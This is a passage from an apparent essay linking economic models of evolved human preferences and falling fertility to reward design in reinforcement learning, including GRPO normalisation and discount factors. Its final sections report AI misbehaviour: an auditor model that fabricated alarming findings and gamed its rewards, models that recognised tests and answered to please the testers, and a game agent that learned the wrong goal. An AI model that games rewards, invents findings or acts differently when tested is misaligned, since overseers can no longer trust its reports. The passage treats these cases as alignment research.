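Goodman and colleagues also compared the number of children each cohort member had with that person's estimated long-term fitness. They estimated fitness by predicting how many more children each living descendant would have, weighting that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and adding up the results. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children, for example, adds a quarter of 1.6, or 0.4. Estimated fitness rose with family size in nearly a straight line across the whole range, rather than peaking at a moderate number of children, whatever the social position of the cohort member's parents. The number of children that maximized fitness was far above the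 average of 1.7.

Part of this result is automatic, since someone with more children starts with more descendants. But if large families had seriously harmed their children's chances of reproducing, the line would at least have flattened, and it did not. Family sizes were not assigned at random, which is a more serious worry. Parents who were healthier or fonder of children may have had more children and passed these traits on, which would hide some of the harm that a large family does. Sweden also had a strong welfare state and no disaster of the kind the survival argument requires.

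Cohort members from high-status families also had their first child later, at age 27.2 on average compared with 25.8 for the others. They had about as many grandchildren but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. Having children later would reduce their share of later generations in a growing population, but it does not in a population below replacement. Goodman and colleagues point out that shorter generations may then bring a line to extinction sooner.

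#### Other tests

Several studies covering fewer generations agree with the Uppsala result. Kaplan and colleagues found in 1995 that among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, the number of grandchildren rose with the number of children, again almost in a straight line. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, compared the number of children each of 409,629 people in a British database had with the number their parents had. The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.1, whereas a trade-off would have made it negative.

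Contrary evidence comes from before the demographic transition. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the 18th and 19th centuries and found a trade-off between the number of children and their later success. One would expect this if having fewer children and devoting more to each raised fitness while many children died young. The same behaviour would then lower fitness when nearly all children survive.

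### Is selection closing the gap?

If people who want large families have more children, and their children inherit that preference, fertility should eventually rise again. Collins and Page (2018) try to estimate how fast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Heritability is the share of variation between people that genetic differences explain. Most estimates for fertility in modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before birth rates fell and rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling, perhaps because inherited differences in what people want matter more once people can choose how many children to have.

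Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average couple has. If couples average 1.5 children, and family sizes vary as they would by chance (a Poisson distribution), the average child comes from a family of 2.5. The difference is always one child under this assumption. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation's average therefore rises by 0.3 × 1, or 0.3 children.

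Collins and Page add this effect to the United Nations' projection method. In their projection, world fertility at the end of the century is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and Europe's is 2.46 instead of 1.83. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

So far, European fertility has fallen instead of rising. If selection raised it by 0.3 children per woman each 30-year generation and nothing else changed, the EU would need about 75 years to climb from 1.34 to 2.1. But the EU's rate has fallen by 0.23 from its highest level of the past two decades, enough to cancel 23 years of such selection. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could speed up or slow down the recovery. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes that their projection assumes fertility would otherwise stop falling near replacement, and recent figures make that assumption look optimistic.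 The heritability may also be lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the rate of increase.

A high-fertility group will not necessarily take over, either. If women in a religious community have 2.6 children on average and a quarter of the children leave and adopt the majority's habits, only 1.95 children per woman stay and the community shrinks. In a 2014 model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, fertility falls when a low-fertility lifestyle appears and recovers as people who resist it multiply. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing faster than selection can act, fertility may stay low.

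#### What selection is acting on

Selection would close the gap between preferences and fitness only if it strengthened the desire for children or another motive that leads to having them. Genetic studies suggest that selection is partly acting in other ways.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores for each person in the British database. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical associations between many genetic variants and a trait, such as years of education. People whose scores predicted more education and higher earnings had fewer children. The effects were small and were concentrated among people with low incomes and little education. Several average scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births.

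Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation, in which higher wages make children more affordable but also increase the income parents lose for each hour of childcare. If the lost income matters more, people with traits that raise wages will have fewer children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether the scores might instead reflect how much people want children. In their model, differences in that desire should matter more at higher levels of earning ability, but the observed effects were weaker among people with more income and education.

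Other work links fertility to physical traits. A 2023 study of 785,604 Europeans, described in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, linked number of children and childlessness to 43 regions of the genome. These regions are associated with traits such as the age of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age of menopause, as well as age at first birth. Collins and Page cite heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size, so the desire for children may still be evolving. But a rise in fertility would not by itself show that people had come to want what increases their reproductive fitness.

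### The same tastes in a new environment

Genetic change is unlikely to have caused the fall in births. In the modern populations researchers have checked, people who had more children left more descendants, so selection favored higher fertility even as fertility fell. The decline has also lasted only about 200 years, or seven generations. Instead, the environment changed, including schools, wages, contraceptives and the families people saw around them.

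Whichever explanation is right, births could have fallen without a change in inherited preferences. If contraception or the cost of education reduced births, people's tastes for sex, comfort and successful children could have stayed the same. In the example with 8 and 24 units, parents had the same wish when they had four children as when they had 1.5. If imitation reduced births, people's ideas about the right family size changed, but their inherited tendency to copy successful people did not.

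Rayo and Robson claim only that their utility function was the best available for hunter-gatherers. Evolved tastes do not change when sex stops leading to births, when status stops leading to more surviving children, or when people learn more about reproduction. Couples today understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, and many use that knowledge to have fewer children because they never wanted to leave as many descendants as possible.

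## Similar devices in reinforcement learning

People who build reinforcement learners face much the same choice as Nature in the economists' models. They have an objective, but the learner is trained only to increase its reward, which is a number. They can make the reward equal to the objective or different from it.

At each step, the learner observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. Many learners estimate the total future reward that each action leads to, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the estimate for an action is 2. The learner takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the highest estimate is 3. The new estimate based on this step is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so a learner that corrects a tenth of its error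 raises its estimate from 2 to 2.17. Other learners use policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

The correspondence is exact for intermediate goods, at least in how the two fields state the problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness, averaged over the environments it might be placed in. Replacing "reward function" with "utility function" gives Nature's problem in the economic models. They cite Samuelson and Swinkels for a related view.

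In Singh and colleagues' "boxes" experiment, a learner moved around a six-by-six grid with a box in two of the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the learner ate it in the step after opening the box. Fitness was the amount of food eaten in 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, and also gave 0.1 or 0.2 when a box had just opened and the learner was still hungry. A learner with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. With the best reward function that rewarded only eating, the learner mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

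In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the learner's 20,000-step life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, so the learner already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. Learners with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

The search included rewards based only on eating, so the best reward function had to do at least as well as those. It did better, and a second experiment shows how large the difference can be. In that experiment, a learner searched three corridors for a worm that was visible only once the learner reached it. After each meal, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The learner planned with a model that left out where it had recently been, so it kept expecting food in the wrong places.

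| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave much more weight to actions not tried recently than to eating. This resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which a taste compensates for a fixed fault in how the organism interprets its evidence. The cause was different in the boxes experiment, where the learner could eventually have found the best behaviour but did not live long enough. Singh and colleagues add that a reward for fitness alone would be enough for a learner with a long life, an unchanging environment and a method sure to find the best behaviour. Rayo and Robson's ideal organism, which needs no utility function other than fitness, is the equivalent case in economics.

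Engineers also use "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their influence fades as the learner gains experience, so they are a poorer match for a taste for food, which lasts for life and can permanently change what an organism does. The learner in the corridors needed such a lasting change.

Later work extends the comparison to populations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function "aligned with evolution" if maximising it also maximises fitness. When other agents are learning too, the best reward function depends on what they do, so it may never stop changing. Finding rewards that work across many environments also remains difficult. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing general-purpose rewards fail in characteristic ways, though some may make up for each other's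 weaknesses.

### Rewards measured against a standard

In Rayo and Becker's model, happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a reference point that moves with the organism's prospects. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether moving standards would also help a reinforcement learner. The learner's reward was

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the reward from the task, Q is the learner's current estimate for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The second term measures the result against an expectation and the third against an aspiration. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration that brought in the most task reward over a lifetime.

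In the main experiments, a learner looked for food on a grid that also contained walls, poison and places that were hard to leave. The table shows the total task reward for the best learner of each kind. Lifetimes differed between environments, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
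| Small grid, learner can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, learner moves to a random place after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, learner moves to a random place after eating | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

The aspiration helps because it makes the learner explore. Suppose food is worth 1, the aspiration is 0.95 and the learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every place. An empty place gives a reward of −0.95, so the learner soon prefers places it has not tried. Without an aspiration, an empty place gives 0 and looks no worse than an untried one, so the learner wanders until it happens to find the food.

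The aspiration also makes it easier for a learner to leave a place where the food has run out. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the food forever has a value of 100 to a learner without an aspiration, but only 5 to one with an aspiration of 0.95. If the food disappears and each learner corrects a tenth of its error, both values fall by 0.1 on the next visit. That is 2% of the value for the learner with an aspiration but only 0.1% for the one without, so the learner without an aspiration stays much longer.

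These benefits apply while the learner is still learning. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step does not change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, so a learner that already knew everything would gain nothing from a fixed aspiration.

#### When comparison did harm

On the large grid, some learners with a fixed aspiration began to avoid the food. In a simplified version, eating sent the learner back to its starting place. The learner passed through that place often, and its reward there fell short of its aspiration each time, so the place acquired a very low value. The learner then took three steps to reach food one step away, because eating meant going back. Adding the expectation term prevented this, since a result of 0 is better than expected when the learner expects something negative. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through life also helped.

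Other problems appeared when learners chose repeatedly among ten gambles. When all the gambles were nearly as good as the best one, comparison did not improve the learners' choices and made their own reward much lower. When the average payoffs drifted constantly, a learner with a fixed aspiration earned 30,880, while a learner with no aspiration earned 32,220. A learner whose aspiration rose throughout its life earned 34,609, although its own reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues compare this to people who earn more and more without becoming happier.

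The gains may also depend on how crudely the learners explored, because apart from comparison, they mainly explored by occasionally trying a random action. When the gambles had clearly different averages that did not change, the best learner with a moving aspiration earned 4,796, while a standard method that tracks its own uncertainty earned 4,876. That method did worse than comparison after a sudden change, which it was not designed to handle.

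This correspondence is partial. Both models measure results against a standard that should suit local conditions, and on the small grid the best aspiration was close to what Rayo and Becker would predict. When the learner could stay at the food, the best aspiration was 0.9 and the learner earned an average of 0.84 per step. When eating moved it elsewhere, the best aspiration was 0.05 and it earned 0.06. But for unchanging gambles with clearly different average payoffs, the best fixed aspiration was 3.5, although the best gamble paid only 1 on average. A standard that high works by making every familiar option disappointing. It can't help an organism distinguish the best option from the runner-up, which is the standard's purpose in Rayo and Becker's model.

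### Baselines

Many methods subtract a baseline from the reward before they use it. In a policy gradient method, this leaves the average update unchanged. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner takes action a. The method changes the learner's parameters in the direction

reward × ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters. Subtracting b from every reward therefore changes the average update by −b times

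Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a), and the second because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for language models. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action taken.

A baseline makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose a learner with one parameter answers a question correctly half the time. A correct answer moves the parameter up by half the reward, and a wrong answer moves it down by half the reward. If the reward is 101 for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one, the updates are 50.5 and −50, which average 0.25. If we subtract a baseline of 100.5 from both rewards, every update is exactly 0.25.

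This is the same statistical device as the peer comparison in Rayo and Becker's model, where subtracting the neighbours' average removes the effect of the weather. Both subtractions remove variation unrelated to the choice, but the organism needs this to tell options apart, while the learner needs it to learn quickly.

### Clipping and adaptive scales

Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, can change what a learner is trained to maximize. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for every game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but the clipped reward is 1. Two rewards of 10 points then count for twice as much as a ghost, so the learner is trained to score often, regardless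 of how many points it gets each time. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this worked well because many Atari games happen to suit a player that collects as many rewards as possible.

A learner with clipped rewards resembles an organism whose outcomes all exceed its top threshold, because neither can tell good outcomes from excellent ones. Unlike the fixed clipping limits, the organism's thresholds eventually move.

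Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an adaptive scale called PopArt. It tracks the average and standard deviation of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network to predict how many standard deviations each value lies above or below the average. When the average or standard deviation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. For example, if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, an output of 2 means 20 points. If the average then rises to 50 and the standard deviation to 30, PopArt changes the output to −1, which still means 20 points.

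PopArt worked much better than an ordinary scale. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single learner played 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards. Its median score was 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most Atari learners with unclipped rewards by then used a curved scale that compresses large values, and that this scale had done significantly better than PopArt.

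PopArt and the moving thresholds of Robson and colleagues both adapt a scale to recent outcomes, but they correspond only partly. When an organism's thresholds move, the same fruit tree gives it a different utility, and the organism may no longer be able to tell two poor trees apart. PopArt is designed to keep the meaning of each prediction fixed when its scale changes.

### Group-relative rewards

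*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models that Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, calls the de facto standard. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. The group average replaces a separate reward-predicting network, which is typically about as large as the language model.

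Suppose one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, none is better or worse than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Dividing by the spread also removes the size of the rewards. If the correct answer earned 1,000 instead of 1, its advantage would still be 1.73. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed the square root of one less than the group size, so 1.73 is the largest possible in a group of four. In a group of two, the advantages show only which answer did better. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give advantages of 1 and −1, as do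 rewards of 1 and 0.

Subtracting the group's average score is harmless, even though the average includes the answer being judged. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this is the same as subtracting the average score of the other answers, apart from a constant factor (3/4 in a group of four). Dividing by the spread of the scores, however, changes the objective.

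#### What dividing by the spread changes

Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. With subtraction alone, the strength of the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). The standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups, dividing by it makes the strength proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead.

| Chance of success | Strength without division | Strength with division |
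|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.22 |

Division reduces the influence of the 50% question from 5.3 to 2.3 times that of the 5% question. Liu and colleagues call the resulting extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) applies similar mathematics to training data from groups with different preferences, but argues that groups with moderate pass rates dominate training under GRPO. The two criticisms are compatible, because division reduces the dominance of moderate pass rates without removing it.

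The learner with division maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises steeply near 0 and 1, instead of its average success rate. On this scale, raising a question's success rate from 1% to 6% counts for slightly more than raising another's from 50% to 64%. A designer who cared only about the number of correct answers would much prefer the second improvement.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect using a language model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Division raised the share of the training signal from extreme problems from 14% to 25% in very large groups, but only from 14% to 17% in groups of eight. The effect is weaker in small groups because their answers to extreme problems are often all right or all wrong. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems gave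 no signal.

#### Is the division worth keeping?

Liu and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the spread and a division by the length of each answer. The division by length had made the penalty per word smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. Models trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. Because both divisions were removed together, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread alone.

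There is also a case for keeping the division. Ge argues that it adjusts the size of each update to how sharply the objective curves for that question. In experiments, models with 1.5 billion parameters did better when trained with the division than without it, but it made no clear difference for models with 7 billion. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the division makes updates noisier. Extra weight on hard questions can also help a learner that would otherwise neglect them. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, success on the initially hardest quarter of questions reached 99% with division and 88% without it. Each question in this simulation had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or harm another, whereas in a real language model it might.

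Another common remedy, called DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new ones. This avoids useless updates but introduces a different bias, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. Any group of four that is kept contains at least one correct answer, so its average score is at least 0.25. A correct answer scores 1, which is at most 0.75 above the group average but 0.95 above the model's true success rate. Dividing by the spread rescales this error but does not remove it.

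The division also causes trouble when an answer's reward depends on the other answers, for example when a bonus encourages variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that dividing shifted the mix of two answers that training settled on by up to 19 percentage points. Its experiments therefore subtract the average but do not divide.

Published methods differ. *AgentMath* (2025) and *BiasGRPO* (2026) still divide by the spread. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) divides and also discards unanimous groups. According to *SocialRL* (2026), the error from estimating the average and spread from a small group shrinks in proportion to the group's size, but larger groups bring the difficulty bias closer to its full strength instead of removing it.

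GRPO's division by the spread of rewards resembles efficient coding only in how the two are described. In the threshold models, an organism with few thresholds puts them where they prevent the most harmful mistakes. GRPO has no such limit on what it can distinguish. Dividing by the spread keeps the answers to a question in the same order but changes how much each question counts relative to the others, which has no counterpart in the threshold models.

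### Discount factors as design choices

A discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward 100 steps away 37% of its full weight, while a factor of 0.9 gives it less than 0.003%. If a task has a 1% chance of ending at each step, a learner should use a factor of 0.99 to maximize its expected total reward, exactly as the models of time preference discount for mortality. But designers often discount future rewards even when the objective weights them all equally. Singh and colleagues set the factor at 0.99 for their foragers but counted every meal equally when they measured fitness.

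Planning with a discount that is absent from the objective can improve results. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). A planner that estimates how its environment works from limited data makes errors, which can add up over a long horizon. A shorter horizon also reduces the number of plans that could look best under some estimate, so the planner is less likely to choose one that merely fits accidents in its data.

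A made-up example shows the trade-off. Option A's reward today is 1 higher than option B's. The planner is given this difference but has to estimate the difference at each of the next ten steps, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. In one environment, the later rewards are equal, so A is better. In another, B's reward is 0.3 higher at each later step, so B is better by 2 in total. The table shows how often the planner chooses wrongly.

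| | No discounting | Discount factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better, little data | 38% | 4% |
| B is better, little data | 26% | 89% |
| A is better, 100 times as much data | 0.1% | 0% |
| B is better, 100 times as much data | 0% | 100% |

With little data, discounting helps if most choices are like the first and hurts if most are like the second, but with plenty of data it can only hurt. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern in simulations, where the best horizon grew longer as the planner gained data or started with better knowledge of the environment. The horizon can also vary by state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), a learner estimated its model's error around each state and looked less far ahead where the error was large, which made learning considerably more efficient.

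A short horizon can also lead a planner to gather too little information, because the benefits often come late. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that valued only reward with one that also valued information. In one task, the two behaved identically with a discount factor of 0.9, making only about two observations. With a factor of 0.99, the planner that valued information had a success rate 22 percentage points higher than the other.

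A discount factor chosen for these reasons resembles the evolved rate of time preference only in name, because the evolved rate comes from population growth and mortality and is therefore part of fitness itself. It is more like the taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, since both distort the agent's goal to make up for its errors. If our ancestors predicted the distant future badly, selection could have made them less patient than growth and mortality alone would imply, but the models of time preference leave this out.

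A learner can also use several discount factors at once. Sozou had shown that averaging constant-rate discount curves over an unknown risk gives a hyperbolic curve. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) applied this to a network that estimated values for many discount factors and combined them to approximate hyperbolically discounted values. Learning about many horizons often improved play on Atari games, even when the learner used only one of them to choose actions.

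Brains may also discount future rewards at several rates. Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that different dopamine neurons in mice responded as if they had different discount rates. A neuron's rate in one task was related to its rate in another, which suggests that the rate is partly a property of the cell. The recordings do not show how the brain combines these rates when the animal chooses. Choices based on a fixed average of many rates could show preference reversals, but choices based on a single rate would not.

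## What the models imply for rewarding AI systems

The economists built their models to explain organisms, so any lesson for designers of AI systems is an inference. The lessons apply best when a learner acts on its reward as an organism acts on its utility, and when the designer, like Nature in the models, has information the learner lacks.

### Bonuses for intermediate steps

Suppose a designer gives a coding agent a reward of 1 for each working program. Before delivering a program, the agent can do an extra round of tests and repairs, which removes some faults and introduces others. The designer thinks the agent skips this round too often and wants to add a bonus for doing it.

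A bonus should cover only the part of a step's value that the learner misjudges, as Samuelson and Swinkels showed for food, and only cases where the learner is almost indifferent matter in setting it. So the bonus for the extra round should not simply be what the round is usually worth. In this made-up example, the designer has compared the agent's estimates with the results.

| Agent's estimate of what the extra round adds to the chance of success | What it really adds, on average |
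|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.04 |
| −0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best bonus is 0.05. The agent will then do the extra round whenever its estimate is above −0.05, which is exactly when the round helps. Even if most programs fall in the last row, where the agent's estimate is right, the agent needs the bonus for the others. A bonus of 0.20, the usual value of the round, would do harm because an agent with an estimate of −0.15 would do the round and lower its chance of success by 0.08.

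Selection arrives at such a number by trial and error over many generations, but a designer can measure it by deciding the close cases at random and comparing the results.

The biological model leaves out the problem of repetition. Its organism accepts or refuses a meal once, and real hunger fades as an animal eats. An agent that could collect the bonus repeatedly would earn as much from twenty pointless rounds of testing as from a working program. The bonus therefore needs a limit, just as fullness limits eating.

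### How much weight the designer's knowledge deserves

In Rayo and Robson's model, the pull towards Nature's preferred action depends on how precise Nature's information is compared with the individual's. Suppose a designer thinks the ideal summary of a document is 100 words long, while a learner judges from the reader's question that it should be 200. If both judgements are equally precise, the best length is 150 words. The designer can produce this length with a penalty on the squared distance from 100, using a multiplier of 1.

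Suppose the learner gets better at judging what readers need, and the variance of its errors falls to a quarter of what it was. The multiplier should then fall to ¼, and the learner would write 180 words. If the designer keeps the old penalty, the learner will keep writing 150.

Better information does not always remove the need for a bonus. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an organism's information about accepting an option improves from worthless to perfect. The best bonus for accepting falls from at least 1 to 2/3, but not to zero, because the organism's information about what happens if it refuses is still worthless.

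Both models assume that the learner also cares about the objective. If it cares about something else, better information helps it pursue that instead, so the models don't justify trusting more capable systems in general.

Firm penalties may also be justified even when the learner seems well informed, for the same reason that people fear snakes more than mushrooms. An agent that deletes files without a backup may do so hundreds of times before it destroys something irreplaceable, so its clean record would be poor evidence that the habit is safe.

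### When a proxy stops working

Contraception weakened the link between sex and births faster than natural selection could change people's tastes. The designer of an AI system can make changes more quickly, by replacing the reward between training runs.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had to do this twice. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and the auditor learned to make up alarming ones. The second was a yes-or-no reward for investigations of models in which the experimenters had planted a behaviour, and the auditor gamed that too. Across the two rewards, auditors learned to invent findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

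The third reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

When birth rates fell, people's environment had changed but their inherited tastes had not, whereas in this experiment the learner itself changed. An alarming report may be a fair sign of a good investigation until training starts to favour alarming reports, and then the auditor finds easier ways to produce them. A designer therefore has to recheck a proxy during training, even if the environment stays the same, and needs a measure of quality that the reward does not use.

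### What designers can do that Nature cannot

Unlike Nature in Rayo and Robson's model, a designer can explain the objective to a language model. A good explanation might seem to make proxies unnecessary, since an individual who knew everything Nature knows would need no utility from anything except fitness.

But that individual already has whatever utility function Nature gave it and only has to learn the facts. Explaining an aim to a learner does not make the learner adopt it, just as learning about natural selection has not made people want as many descendants as possible.

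Designers can also change what a model learns from training by changing its instructions. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable during training, so the exploit no longer goes against their instructions. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the harm to the model's behaviour elsewhere but does not remove it.

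Testing and retraining are further advantages, but a model may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between a user and a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs), concluded that they were being tested, and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

The designer of an AI system has to measure its success, and the grader can be wrong. Natural selection is simpler in this respect because it works without measuring fitness. An organism either leaves descendants or does not.

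### Evolution as a precedent

Two different comparisons between evolution and AI are in use, and they are easy to confuse.

| In evolution | If the designer is like Nature | If training is like selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The designer's objective | Reward |
| Utility function | Reward | Whatever the trained model pursues |

The design lessons use the middle column of the table, while the best-known argument from evolution uses the right-hand column. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made that argument in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Selection favoured only fitness, they argue, yet it produced minds that want other things. For example, people like sweetness and now make sweeteners with almost no calories. Training that favours only reward may also produce minds that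 want something else.

The economic models support the premise that human preferences differ from reproductive fitness, but their explanation limits the comparison with AI systems. Selection favoured wanting food for its own sake because this made up for what people did not know about reproduction. An AI system that understands its own training may not have the ignorance that made such wants useful. The human case also suggests that preferences can differ from what selection or training rewards without this showing in behaviour until conditions change.

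#### Genes and brains

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between selection and training. Pope is arguing against the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead as human capabilities did, but the objection matters for values too. Selection changes only genes, so most of what an animal learns during its life dies with it, whereas training changes the network that produces the model's behavior. On this view, training a model is more like one person's learning than like evolution.

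The economic models assume that Nature cannot give an individual a great deal of knowledge, but training can put that much into a network. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will have a gap of the same size or kind as the one between human preferences and reproductive fitness.

Training adjusts a network directly, but this is not a strong reason to expect that a model will want what its training rewards. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues cite, a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour during training, so the reward could not distinguish them. Similarly, in Rayo and Robson's model, quite different utility functions can lead to the same choices.

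Selection and training also share some mathematics. Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, this change depends on the covariance between the trait and reproductive success.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that it sounds confident in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It then sounds confident in 60% of its answers overall. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60% without changing those two rates, the model will sound confident in 64% of its answers, even though the reward does not depend on tone.

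*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this effect in a simple simulated learner trained with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers. The reward depended on an action's quality and not on the trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with poor quality. It could not change when none of the available actions displayed it. The results closely matched the Price equation.

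So training can spread unrewarded traits much as selection does, despite the differences between genes and networks, but the equation does not predict which traits will correlate with reward in a large model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could eventually use such measurements to settle questions that people now argue by analogy.

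#### Do people still want what selection favoured?

Another reply is that the human precedent is reassuring, because people still eat, look for partners, compete for status and love their children, and the world's population is more than eight billion.

The models predict this overlap, because selection favored these tastes for their results. But the argument confuses the means, sex and status, with the end, descendants. People still wanted sex and status when these led to fewer births. The size of the population mainly reflects lower mortality and how well those tastes worked in the past. The precedent would therefore encourage only a designer who cared about the equivalent of sex and status rather than the equivalent of descendants.

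### Do trained models pursue the reward?

People who understand natural selection rarely adopt fitness as their goal, but the economic models give some reason to think AI systems could differ. In these models, a fully informed organism does best by wanting only fitness. Similarly, an AI system that can work out what its grader rewards will get the most reward by aiming at exactly that.

Human tastes evolved long before anyone understood reproduction, but a language model has usually read about graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

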